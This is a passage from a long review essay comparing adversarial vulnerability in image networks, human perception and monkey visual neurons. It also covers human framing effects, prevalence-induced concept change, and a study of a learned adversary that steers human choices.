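Both sets of figures are accurate, but the averages better show how similar people and networks are. Of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, none agreed with the machine on most of the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from colour and shape. One pattern, which a network classified as a volcano, contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the other options are a baseball and a penguin, so the researchers instead offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also have a bright orange curve. When they chose alternatives this way for ten patterns, agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, from 49.8% with random alternatives. Chance was 25%.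 The network had selected its label from 1,000 options with over 99% confidence.

People found it no easier to match patterns to the networks' labels when the patterns fooled several networks. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that ten networks labelled confidently and mostly in the same way. When the alternative labels named objects that shared the pattern's visible features, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. The researchers also made new static-like patterns to fool two networks, and people matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance.

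Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this criticism. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. People can make this distinction, but an image classifier has to pick the best label it has. They also suggest that the faintest attacks may fail on people because of the limits of the eye rather than the way people recognise objects. Some are too faint to change any pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many images that fool networks, such as objects in unusual colours or poses, differ from ordinary ones in ways that people clearly see but ignore.

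If the eye's limits explain some of people's resistance, an engineer could easily copy that protection by blurring a network's input. But Elsayed and colleagues included a simulated retina when they calculated their attack, so this kind of blurring does not by itself stop an attacker who accounts for it.

### Attacks built on robustified models

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found the largest effects, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Zack M. Davis's essay describes their experiments with changes of length 30. The researchers attacked four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three robustified with different budgets. They showed the altered pictures to people online for 200 milliseconds, with no mask, and asked them to choose from nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

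At an L2 budget of 30, attacks built on the best robustified model changed about 90% of people's answers. Attacks of the same size built on the ordinary model had almost no effect. Attacks designed to make people see a particular animal succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They worked nearly as well on photographs from the internet and social media (55%), and better on random noise (70%).

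Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each picture, a budget of 30 would change each value by about 20 brightness steps out of 255, which is more than the largest budget in the omelette experiments. But the size of the change alone doesn't explain the result. In pictures this size, the 2018 budget of 32 steps per value would allow an L2 change of up to 49, and attacks of that kind raised people's error rate by only a few points.

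The type of model seems to matter more. Robustified models rely less on faint patterns, so an attacker has to change more robust features that people also use, such as the shape of a head or the texture of fur. Images made using models robustified with an L2 training budget of 3 or 10 could steer people's answers, but those made using a model with a budget of 1 were much less effective.

People still resisted the attacks better than the models did. Attacks on people usually had to be about twice as large to change answers as often as attacks on a separately trained copy of the robustified model. This advantage is modest, and the test favoured people because the attacks had been optimised against a model that was very similar to the copy but very different from the human visual system. Gaziv and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on human sensitivity, since attacks optimised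 against a model closer to human vision should be stronger.

The attacks were about equally effective whether people saw the pictures for 100 or 800 milliseconds. This is evidence against the idea that feedback protects people once they have time to use it. It does not rule that idea out, because even the shortest display had no mask to interrupt the brain's processing, and the longest lasted less than a second. The result also fits well with the other explanation, that the 2018 attacks may have had little effect on unhurried viewers because of the networks used to build them.

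### Has the person been fooled?

A serious objection is that some of these answers may not be mistakes. If an attack makes the dog in a photograph look like a bird, a person who answers "bird" may be describing the new picture correctly. Gaziv and colleagues count any answer other than the original category as an error, so their 90% would include such cases.

They reply in part that the altered pictures stay close to the originals. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and the change is at most 30. They also blended each original with a random photograph from the target category, up to the same limit of 30, and this did not steer people's answers. Such a blend moves only about 23% of the way to a typical second photograph, so the second photograph is only faintly visible.

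However, pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Suppose someone pastes part of a second photograph over the first. If the two photographs differ by 130 in total and the difference is spread evenly, replacing a fraction f of the picture changes it by 130√f. A budget of 30 is therefore enough to replace about 5% of the picture, or a square of 52 by 52 pixels. People can recognise most CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels square, so this is enough room for a small but recognisable bird. An optimised attack can also use the dog's own outline and colours.

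The same problem can arise with smaller budgets when pictures are tiny. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on CIFAR-100 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which is assumed in benchmarks to be too small to change what a picture shows. Attacks that fooled one model "not infrequently" changed what people saw in a similar way. This observation comes from looking at examples, but it agrees with the human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images, some of which looked like a different object.

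To call an answer a mistake, we need a standard for what the altered picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues used the original label, assuming their changes were too small to alter how an unhurried person would classify the picture. This is reasonable for brief displays because we can check the answer by giving the person a longer look. If someone sees a snake at 63 milliseconds and a spider after ten seconds, the first answer was wrong. We can't check this way when people already have all the time they want, and Elsayed and colleagues wrote that experiments on unhurried viewers would need something better than human labels.

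The original label can't always be the standard for what a picture shows. By that standard, the network would be right about the photographs that Borji turned into coloured noise, and anyone who saw only noise would be wrong. But if the standard is what most people see, the test becomes circular again, because the majority can never be wrong.

A network's mistake on an attacked picture of a chihuahua looks absurd because people can see that the dog has not changed. People have no similar way to check human vision from the outside. If an attack exploited a weakness that everyone shared, its victims would probably insist that the picture showed a bird.

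The omelette experiments avoid the dispute because the changes were small enough that the pictures still plainly showed omelettes. But people could choose either picture as the more cat-like without contradicting that, so their choices weren't mistakes. The experiments show that the attack influenced people, not that it fooled them. The 2018 experiment comes closest to showing real mistakes, but the effect was a few percentage points in people who had seen each picture for less than a tenth of a second.

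The fixed set of answers also limits what we can conclude from Gaziv and colleagues' results. Even people who recognised the picture as a dog edited to look like a bird had to choose one animal from the nine buttons. It would help to let people describe the picture freely, with no time limit, and then ask what the original photograph had shown. A person who could still name the dog would not have been misled about the original. Whether people notice that a picture has been altered is a separate question. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, reports little relation between how noticeable an alteration was and how many networks it fooled.

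For some purposes the dispute doesn't matter. Suppose an attacker removes the signs of a tumour from a medical scan. A doctor who describes the altered scan accurately will still miss the tumour, and the patient suffers whether or not that counts as a mistake. A comparison of people with machines should apply the same standard to both. If "bird" is a mistake when a robustified model gives it, it is also a mistake when a person does, and if it is a fair description of the altered picture, neither was fooled. By either standard, robustified models and people respond to these attacks in broadly similar ways.

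Gaziv and colleagues' results disprove the claim that small optimised changes to an image have no effect on what people see. But they don't show that people have a weakness like that of ordinary networks, whose answers change when nothing recognisable in the picture has changed.

### Where people and robustified models part ways

A model can be used to find changes that affect people even if it doesn't classify pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robustified models classify pictures as people do in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Using four leading robustified models, they optimised 1,008 pictures so that two of the models would confidently give each picture different labels, such as lion and race car. To keep the pictures looking like objects, they searched only among the outputs of an image generator. Sixty people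 then chose between the two labels, with no time limit.

People agreed with the four models 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the four averages had to centre on 50%. For each choice, two models gave opposite answers, so a person had to agree with exactly one of them. A model that classified pictures as people do could still have scored far above the others, but none did. People agreed with one another much more often, and the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 85% to 87% of the time.

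A fairer comparison uses 17 other robustified models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models that did better on standard tests of robustness did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training thus gives a model some of the features that people use, but it constrains the model's answers only for images close to the training photographs, and the pictures in this experiment were further away.

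In the same experiment, each of the four models agreed with people about 50% of the time on pictures designed around its own weaknesses, compared with 64.6% to 72.0% on pictures designed to divide the other models. Being the target of an attack therefore makes a large difference, and people had an advantage in nearly all the experiments on them because the pictures were optimised against networks. Reznik and colleagues note an earlier suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that individual brains may have their own weaknesses, which remain hidden because attacking one person directly is so hard.

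Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began work on such attacks in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They generated almost 20,000 handwritten digits that were ambiguous to networks, such as a figure between a 3 and a 7, and collected answers from 246 people. A model trained on these answers could predict which digits people would disagree about. Training it further on one person's answers improved its predictions for that person by about 5 percentage points.

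The researchers then had 18 new participants classify 500 digits each, and adapted a model to each participant. For each pair of participants, they generated about 180 new digits intended to make one person see one number and the other person another. Compared with the digits from the first round, the share that split a pair between the two intended numbers rose by about 3 percentage points. Among the digits that split a pair this way, the share on which each person saw the number meant for them rose by about 12 points.

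These gains are modest, but they came from only 500 answers per person, which is far less information than white-box access to a network provides. The new digits were also ambiguous by design, so when one participant saw a 3 and the other a 7, neither had clearly made a mistake.

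## Adversarial images tested on monkey neurons

Researchers can get closer to a white-box attack on monkeys than on people, whom they have had to attack indirectly, through artificial networks or simple models of people's answers. They record from neurons deep in a monkey's visual system, fit a model to those neurons and optimise images against the model. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* to test the common belief that the primate brain is the gold standard of robust vision.

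### Inferior temporal cortex

Signals from the eye pass through a series of visual areas called the ventral stream, which ends in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, activity in IT distinguishes between objects but tolerates changes in their position, size, pose and background. Monkeys and people can identify an object in a single glance of about 200 milliseconds, and Kar (2019) notes that the pattern of activity across IT explicitly represents the object's identity.

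The last layer before classification has a similar role in an image network. Each unit outputs a number for some feature of the picture, and the final step scores each category with a weighted sum of those numbers. Guo and colleagues treat IT as a loose equivalent of this layer because its neurons respond to complex features and together underlie judgements of what an object is. If the brain's robustness comes from how it represents objects, IT is a good place to look for it.

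### Measuring and attacking a neuron

Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in IT. At each site, an electrode picked up the electrical spikes of several neighbouring neurons. Let r(x) be the firing rate of a site when the monkey sees image x. The site's sensitivity to changes in that image is the largest change in firing rate that an attacker can cause within an L2 budget of ε:

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, where the length of δ is at most ε.

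Averaging this over many images gives s(ε). The normalised adversarial sensitivity is then

s̃(ε) = s(ε)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the site's firing rate across unaltered photographs. Suppose that σ is 40 spikes per second and that attacks change the rate by 60 on average. The normalised sensitivity is 1.5. For comparison, if the rates follow a normal distribution, replacing one photograph with another at random changes the rate by about 1.13σ on average, so this attack would have more effect than showing a completely different picture. Dividing by σ removes the units, which makes it possible to compare neurons with the units of an artificial network.

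To find effective attacks, the researchers repeated three steps every day for six days:

1. They took new photographs and, for each site, calculated the change that their model predicted would raise or lower the firing rate most.
2. They showed a monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, with 100 milliseconds of grey in between, and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
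3. They retrained the model on the day's recordings and used the new version for the next day's attacks.

The model was a robustified ResNet-50 with an added layer that predicted the firing rate at each site. By the sixth day, attacks with a budget of 1 had 2.7 times the effect they had on the second day. They also had a much larger effect than random noise or blends with another photograph. Guo and colleagues think this explains why neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive these neurons are to small changes.

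### How the neurons compared with networks

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, which fits the usual view that brains are more robust. But units in two networks that had been made more robust were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

Every site was sensitive to the attacks, and the average response changed even when changes to the image were limited to a length of 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a larger change. It has a length of √3, or about 1.73, because each pixel has three colour values. In a separate test, people saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. With changes of length 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

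The attacks could also override a site's preferences. Guo and colleagues identified the ImageNet categories that made each site fire most and least, then altered photographs from the least preferred category, which for one site was dogs. An average budget of about 4 was enough to raise the firing rate to the level for the preferred category. At a budget of 10, the altered photographs produced an average of 310 spikes per second across 17 sites, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. The altered photographs usually did not look like members of the preferred categories, so a high firing rate at one site does not reliably show that the animal is looking at a particular kind of object.

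The sensitivity figures for the neurons are lower bounds, because sensitivity is defined as the largest change possible within the budget and a better attack can only raise the estimate. The researchers used white-box attacks on the artificial units and kept the best of 100 attempts, but they had only an imperfect model of the neurons.

Guo and colleagues also averaged the results cautiously. Firing rates vary even when the picture stays the same, so averaging absolute differences would count some of this noise as sensitivity. They instead counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction the model had predicted. If an attack meant to raise the rate lowered it by 10 spikes per second, the change counted as −10. Better attacks might therefore show that these sites are more sensitive than the robustified units by a wider margin, and that their advantage over ordinary units is less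 than tenfold.

The evidence is narrow. All 21 sites were in one monkey, and with the short display and early counting window, the recordings mostly captured the first response to a picture, before much feedback could arrive from other areas. Each attack also targeted a single site. If a later area averaged 100 sites with equal weight, moving one by 1σ would move the average by only 0.01σ. An attack on all of them at once might do far more, but Guo and colleagues did not try one. They also did not measure what the monkey perceived; it only had to keep its eyes on a dot.

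### Face-selective neurons

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) had earlier shown the same pictures to monkeys and people. They recorded from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces in two monkeys, and trained a simple classifier to tell human faces from monkey faces using the neurons' joint activity. It was about 98% accurate on unaltered pictures. They then altered human faces to resemble monkey faces and checked how the classifier labelled the neurons' responses. They also tried turning monkey faces and noise into human faces. The changes had L2 lengths of about 21 to 43, much larger than those Guo and colleagues later used.

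At the largest budget, the most effective method made the neurons respond to 21% of the human faces as if they were monkey faces. When the researchers turned that method's patterns upside down as a control, the success rate was still 16%, a difference that could be due to chance. Turning noise into a face was much easier. Blending the noise with a photograph of a face, stretched or shifted to fit, succeeded 91% of the time. The results for monkey faces were hard to interpret because degrading the picture alone often made the classifier choose "human".

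Attacks optimised against 14 ordinary image networks had almost no effect on the monkey neurons. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from brain scans of three people. When an attack changed AlexNet's answer but left a picture looking much the same, activity in the early visual areas stayed similar. Guo and colleagues got a different result because they aimed their attacks at the neurons themselves. Without that result, the brain would seem far more robust than any network.

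Yuan and colleagues also compared how large a change was needed to fool each system half the time. For changes between human and monkey faces, fooling primates took a mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel) more than 100 times as large as fooling networks did. In L2 length, the change was more than 10 times as large. Yuan and colleagues say the ratio is probably too high, because networks are much easier to attack. They tested no robustified networks, so their results don't conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding.

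When the starting picture was noise, the neurons were easier to fool than the networks. Fooling the neurons took a mean squared error of 470, while fooling the networks took 5,310, more than it would take to replace the noise with a real face. This is partly because the search plainly missed better attacks on the networks. The networks also had to rank "human face" above 1,000 other categories, while the classifier had only two options. Still, people also saw faces in the noise after quite small changes. Being quick to detect faces may be useful to a primate, but it also makes some mistakes easy to cause.

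The pictures that shifted the monkeys' neurons most also tended to mislead people most. The match was as close as the differences between individuals allowed. So for these larger changes, activity in face-selective neurons seems to correlate with what people report. It is unclear whether the same holds for changes with a length of 1 to 10.

### Steering groups of neurons

Guy Gaziv, who also led the experiments that changed people's reports with attacks of length 30, has since extended the method to small groups of sites. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to raise the activity of chosen sites without disturbing the others. They ran six experiments on three monkeys. On the first day of each, they recorded how a group of typically ten IT sites responded to natural images.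 Overnight they fitted a robustified ResNet-50 to the recordings and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed the next day.

The altered photographs typically moved the group's activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of its normal variation, about 2.6 times as much as the unintended changes. The effect could be much larger when the target was a single site. One site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for ordinary photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The method also worked when the monkeys saw a sequence of views from one scene for about 180 milliseconds each, as they might when looking around.

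This partly answers the objection that Guo and colleagues attacked only one site at a time. But ten sites are a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT, and the group was much harder to move in some directions than in others. If the directions that matter for recognition are among the hard ones, the animal could be well protected. The optimisation also limited side effects on other sites but not the size of the change to the picture, so the results can't be compared directly with Guo and colleagues' results.

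Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes to the pictures as nearly imperceptible, but they did not formally test this. They suggest that many patterns of IT activity may correspond to the same perception. If so, large shifts in firing might not affect what the animal sees.

The choice of network affects how well images steer neurons, as it does with people's reports. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted an ordinary and a robustified ResNet-50 to the same face-selective sites. The two models predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to make series of pictures intended to raise or lower a site's firing in steps. The correlation between intended and actual firing averaged 0.855 for the robustified model and 0.470 for the ordinary one in one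 monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in a second. The robustified model mainly changed the contours of faces, and the ordinary one mainly changed textures such as hair and fur. Reznik and colleagues cite a fuller 2026 study by the same group that also found stronger control with robustified models.

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026), Wang, Prince and colleagues explain how a model can predict neurons well but steer them badly. Some fine details vary little between natural photographs, so a model that gives them too much weight still makes good predictions. But optimising a picture against that model changes those details, and the real neurons barely respond.

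This is a warning for the NeuroAI roadmap's sensory digital twins, which are models of this kind. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) applied a version of the sensitivity measure to models that predict human brain scans. Changes too small for people to notice greatly altered most of the models' predictions, although the models were accurate on unaltered pictures. The predictions of models built on robustified networks changed much less. A digital twin can therefore match the brain on ordinary photographs and still have an artificial network's weaknesses.

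### The gold standard and the whole animal

These results weaken the claim that the brain's representations are a gold standard. Measured one site at a time, the IT neurons that Guo and colleagues tested were no more stable than the units of adversarially trained networks. An engineer who copied only these neurons' responses would have little reason to expect a more robust network than adversarial training already produces. If monkeys and people are robust to attacks of this size, the stability of individual IT neurons probably doesn't explain it.

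It doesn't follow that the monkey mistook a dog for something else. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception could seem robust when the neurons are so sensitive. Object recognition in primates may not be robust, in which case nobody has yet found the attacks that would show it. Or some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later area that identifies the object. Activity in high-level visual cortex can affect behaviour. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation of this region changed two monkeys' performance on a recognition task. But current from an electrode may change activity in ways that a slightly altered photograph does not.

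Robustified networks show that fairly stable units don't guarantee reliable answers. The four robustified networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make their pictures classified 71% to 80% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 42% to 62% under a white-box attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Such a change has an L2 norm of at most about 6, which is within the range that Guo and colleagues tested on neurons. If people keep giving the right answer under an equally strong attack aimed at them, they must have some protection that these networks lack, which engineers should want to copy.

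Brains and robustified networks can be similarly sensitive without representing objects in the same way. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robustified networks with recordings from IT and the earlier area V4. Adversarial training did not make the networks more similar to the monkeys' brains on a measure based on the decisions each representation would support.

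Guo and colleagues propose testing perception with the same kind of loop, using an observer's answers instead of firing rates to improve the attack. A stronger test than Wei and colleagues' personalised digits would start with pictures the observer reliably recognises and keep the changes within the size limits used on the neurons.

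## Framing effects and other errors of judgement

It is hard to say whether someone who sees a bird in an altered photograph of a dog has made a mistake. Experiments on framing effects largely avoid this problem because they describe the same options in two ways. If people's choices change with the description, some of those choices are inconsistent, whichever option is better.

### The disease problem

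Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. They had to choose between two programmes:

- "If Program A is adopted, 200 people will be saved."
- Program B gives a one-third probability of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody.

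Program A was the choice of 72%. Another 155 students read the same story with these options:

- "If Program C is adopted 400 people will die."
- Program D gives a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 people will.

This time, 78% chose the gamble, Program D.

A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, and B and D are also the same. All four save 200 people on average, because 1/3 × 600 = 200. Yet the share of students who chose the certain outcome fell from 72% for A to 22% for C. Each student saw only one version, so nobody openly contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently given the other version.

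Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life gained or lost counts for slightly less than the one before. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the formulas from a 1992 version of the theory. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25x^0.88. If we take the probabilities at face value, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and the gamble about 93, so people should prefer the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain option is worth about −439 and the gamble about −418, so people should prefer the gamble. The factor of 2.25 represents people's stronger reaction to losses, but it applies to both options and doesn't affect which has the higher value. The reversal comes from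 the curved value function and the change of reference point.

### How large the effect is

The framing effect in the disease problem has replicated well. The Many Labs project (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014) repeated experiments on 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the framing effect was one of the ten that replicated consistently. *To save or lose?* (Im and Chen, 2022) found the effect in all 49 countries it examined. *Accelerating psychological science with metastudies* (DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues, 2022) varied the problem, for example by changing the probabilities or replacing human lives with money, animals or crops.

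| Source | Evidence | Reported effect | Gap in choices of the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 307 students | 72% and 22% | 50 points |
| Meta-analysis reported by Kühberger | More than 40 studies | 63% and 41% | 22 points |
| *Investigating Variation in Replicability* | 36 samples | d = 0.60 | About 28 points |
| *To save or lose?* | 102,830 people | h = 0.612 | About 30 points |
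| DeKay and colleagues | Many variants of the problem | 26 points | 26 points |

Cohen's d and h are standard measures of the difference between two groups. The table converts them to percentage points, assuming that one group's percentage is as far above 50% as the other's is below it. The effect is clearly real, but roughly half as large as in the original experiment.

Moral judgements show a similar effect. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, and found a d of 0.50, along with some evidence that journals had favoured positive results. Some changes of wording matter much less. According to Kühberger, messages that stress the benefits of acting and messages that stress the drawbacks of not acting differ very little in persuasiveness, with a d of about 0.10.

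### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, tested framing on a medical decision. They asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 would die:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
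|---|---|---|
| Dead by the end of treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead within one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead within five years | 66 | 78 |

Participants chose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients would die after each treatment, and others read how many would survive. All three groups of participants, which included patients and experienced physicians, found surgery more attractive when they read about survival. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of participants chose radiation in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a fall in the immediate risk of death from 10% to 0% seems larger than a rise in survival from 90% to 100%.

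A simpler explanation is that some people misread the table of deaths. The 32 deaths within a year include the 10 during treatment, but a reader may add them together. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, a third of them in medicine and a third in statistics. In the survival version 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% in the mortality version. Several students complained that the deaths listed for surgery came to 108 out of 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 for radiation, so surgery appears to lead to more deaths over five years when it leads to fewer.

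When Macchi and Zulato wrote instead that 10 patients would die during surgery, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years, the framing effect disappeared. The original wordings had not meant the same thing to these students. It is less clear that the same mistake explains the 1982 results, because most of those participants still chose surgery in the mortality version.

### Why unfamiliarity is not the cause

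Tversky and Kahneman describe framing effects as failures of invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They contrast choice with vision, where a white circle seen at a sharp angle in dim light still looks round and white because the visual system automatically converts what reaches the eye into a standard form. People don't automatically do the same with choices, so someone who reads that 200 of 600 people will be saved does not usually work out that 400 will die and reconsider the option in those terms.

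The framing effect differs from a failure on unfamiliar input, because the words are ordinary, the arithmetic is easy, and the physicians had experience of medical decisions. If unfamiliarity caused the effect, living through a real epidemic might have reduced it. But *Replicating the "Asian Disease" Framing Paradigm During the 2020 COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a larger effect than usual among 88,181 people surveyed between March and May 2020. These people were also under unusual stress, which may have outweighed any benefit of familiarity. The data come from the same international survey that Im and Chen used, so the two results are not independent.

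DeKay and colleagues found a framing effect even when they included options with unequal expected outcomes. This counts against the objection that the disease problem doesn't reveal a serious error. In that problem, both programmes save the same number of people on average, and participants could not answer that they had no preference, so someone who was indifferent might reasonably let the wording decide.

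Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows people choosing something plainly worse. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most participants (73%) chose the certain gain with the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A version with real money produced a similar pattern of errors.

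### Categories that widen as examples become rare

People can also judge the same case differently when only the frequency of each kind of case changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and asked whether each person was a threat. The faces ranged continuously from very threatening to not very threatening, according to other people's ratings. For half of the students, the share of faces from the threatening half of the scale stayed at 50%. For the rest, it fell to 6% after the first 200 faces. These students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless.

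The same happened when 84 students played members of an ethics committee and judged 240 research proposals. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Levari and colleagues used dots that ranged from purple to blue to test how persistent the effect was. It remained when they told people that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked people to be consistent, and when they also paid them for consistency, though payment seemed to weaken it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

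This is a distribution shift in which no single input is unfamiliar. An image network that has finished training would not normally make this error, because it judges each picture separately. The participants were also not adjusting sensibly to the new frequencies. Suppose a shadow on a scan is equally common in patients with and without a tumour. If half of all patients have tumours, a patient with the shadow has a 50% chance of having one, but if 6% do, the chance is 6%. People guessing at a hidden fact should therefore become less willing to report it as it becomes rarer, but Levari's participants became more willing to report threats.

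In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had 51 people judge whether dots were blue, with and without feedback after each answer on whether it was right. As blue dots became rarer, people widened the category "blue" without feedback but narrowed it with feedback. Lyu and colleagues suggest that without feedback, people notice that they are answering "blue" less often and try to compensate, while with feedback they notice their false alarms and become more cautious.

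Lyu and colleagues cite a simulated baggage check in which people missed far more guns and knives when the share of cases containing them fell from 50% to 2%. So a person who looks for rare faults in a reliable system might raise too many alarms or too few, depending on the feedback they get. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) ask whether the widening of concepts as examples become rarer is universal or depends on context. This matters because the original experiments mostly used cases that varied along a single scale.

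### An adversary trained on human choices

Psychologists devised the disease problem by hand. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search for ways to influence people. Their method had three steps:

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each choice from the choices and events before it.
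2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices. The adversary could practise on this substitute as often as necessary.
3. They used the adversary on new people.

This resembles a transferred attack on an image classifier, except that the adversary changed rewards, the order of events or another player's behaviour instead of pixels.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and a smiling face meant that they had won a cent. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose one particular side. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so it could not give the target side more rewards. The 157 participants still chose the target side 70% of the time, rather than the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. Simulations showed that the adversary placed rewards on the target side when the person was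 likely to choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

If people guessed whenever the adversary didn't determine their choice, it determined 40% of choices, compared with 4% for the faintest attack on the omelette pictures. However, the rewards were people's only reason to prefer either square, and following rewards is usually sensible, so they drew a reasonable conclusion from a misleading sample.

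The attack also depended on a good model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target choice 73.4% of the time, but steered the network that imitated people there only 58.1% of the time.

The second task measured attention. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about the individual participant. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when participants were more likely to make mistakes. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of about 23%.

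The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest any of it with a trustee. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee decided how much to return. One adversary played the trustee and tried to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot in the early rounds to build trust, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than trustees did in a comparison condition with random play. A second adversary aimed for equal total earnings and significantly reduced the earnings gap between the two players.

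Ordinary persuasion gives people a message that they can examine, doubt or discuss with someone else. The first two tasks contained no message, and the adversary never lied about a reward or a symbol. In the reward and trust tasks, it also adapted to each person's earlier choices. A participant who looked back at any single trial would have found nothing wrong with it. The trust game is closer to familiar fraud, since swindlers build up trust before exploiting it. The new element was that the adversary learned this tactic from data, without anyone programming it in. Because the tasks were short and little was at stake, the experiments do not show that the same method could change firmly held preferences or values.

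### Are these really errors?

Some researchers accept these findings but deny that they show people are irrational. Kühberger argues that framing effects come from processes that usually serve people well. One version of this argument is that a description conveys more than its literal meaning. Sher and McKenzie, whose work Kühberger reviews, point out that speakers tend to describe a quantity by whichever part is larger than expected. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half full if it was empty before. A listener who hears that 200 people will be saved may therefore reasonably infer that this is a good result.

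The disease problem also describes one option less fully than the other. The gamble's description covers both possible outcomes, but Program A's mentions only the 200 people who will be saved. A reader who thinks some of the other 400 might survive too has a good reason to choose A. Kühberger reports that when researchers said that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, the framing effect disappeared. Prospect theory doesn't readily explain this, because the outcomes haven't changed.

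But inferences from wording can't explain everything. In the experiment with two money choices, nothing in the wording suggested that the worse combination was better. Animals show a similar effect without any language. Kühberger describes an experiment with starlings that were used to getting either one or seven pellets. The birds then chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an equal chance of two or six. Their willingness to gamble depended on what they were used to, in a way comparable to people's choices about gains and losses.

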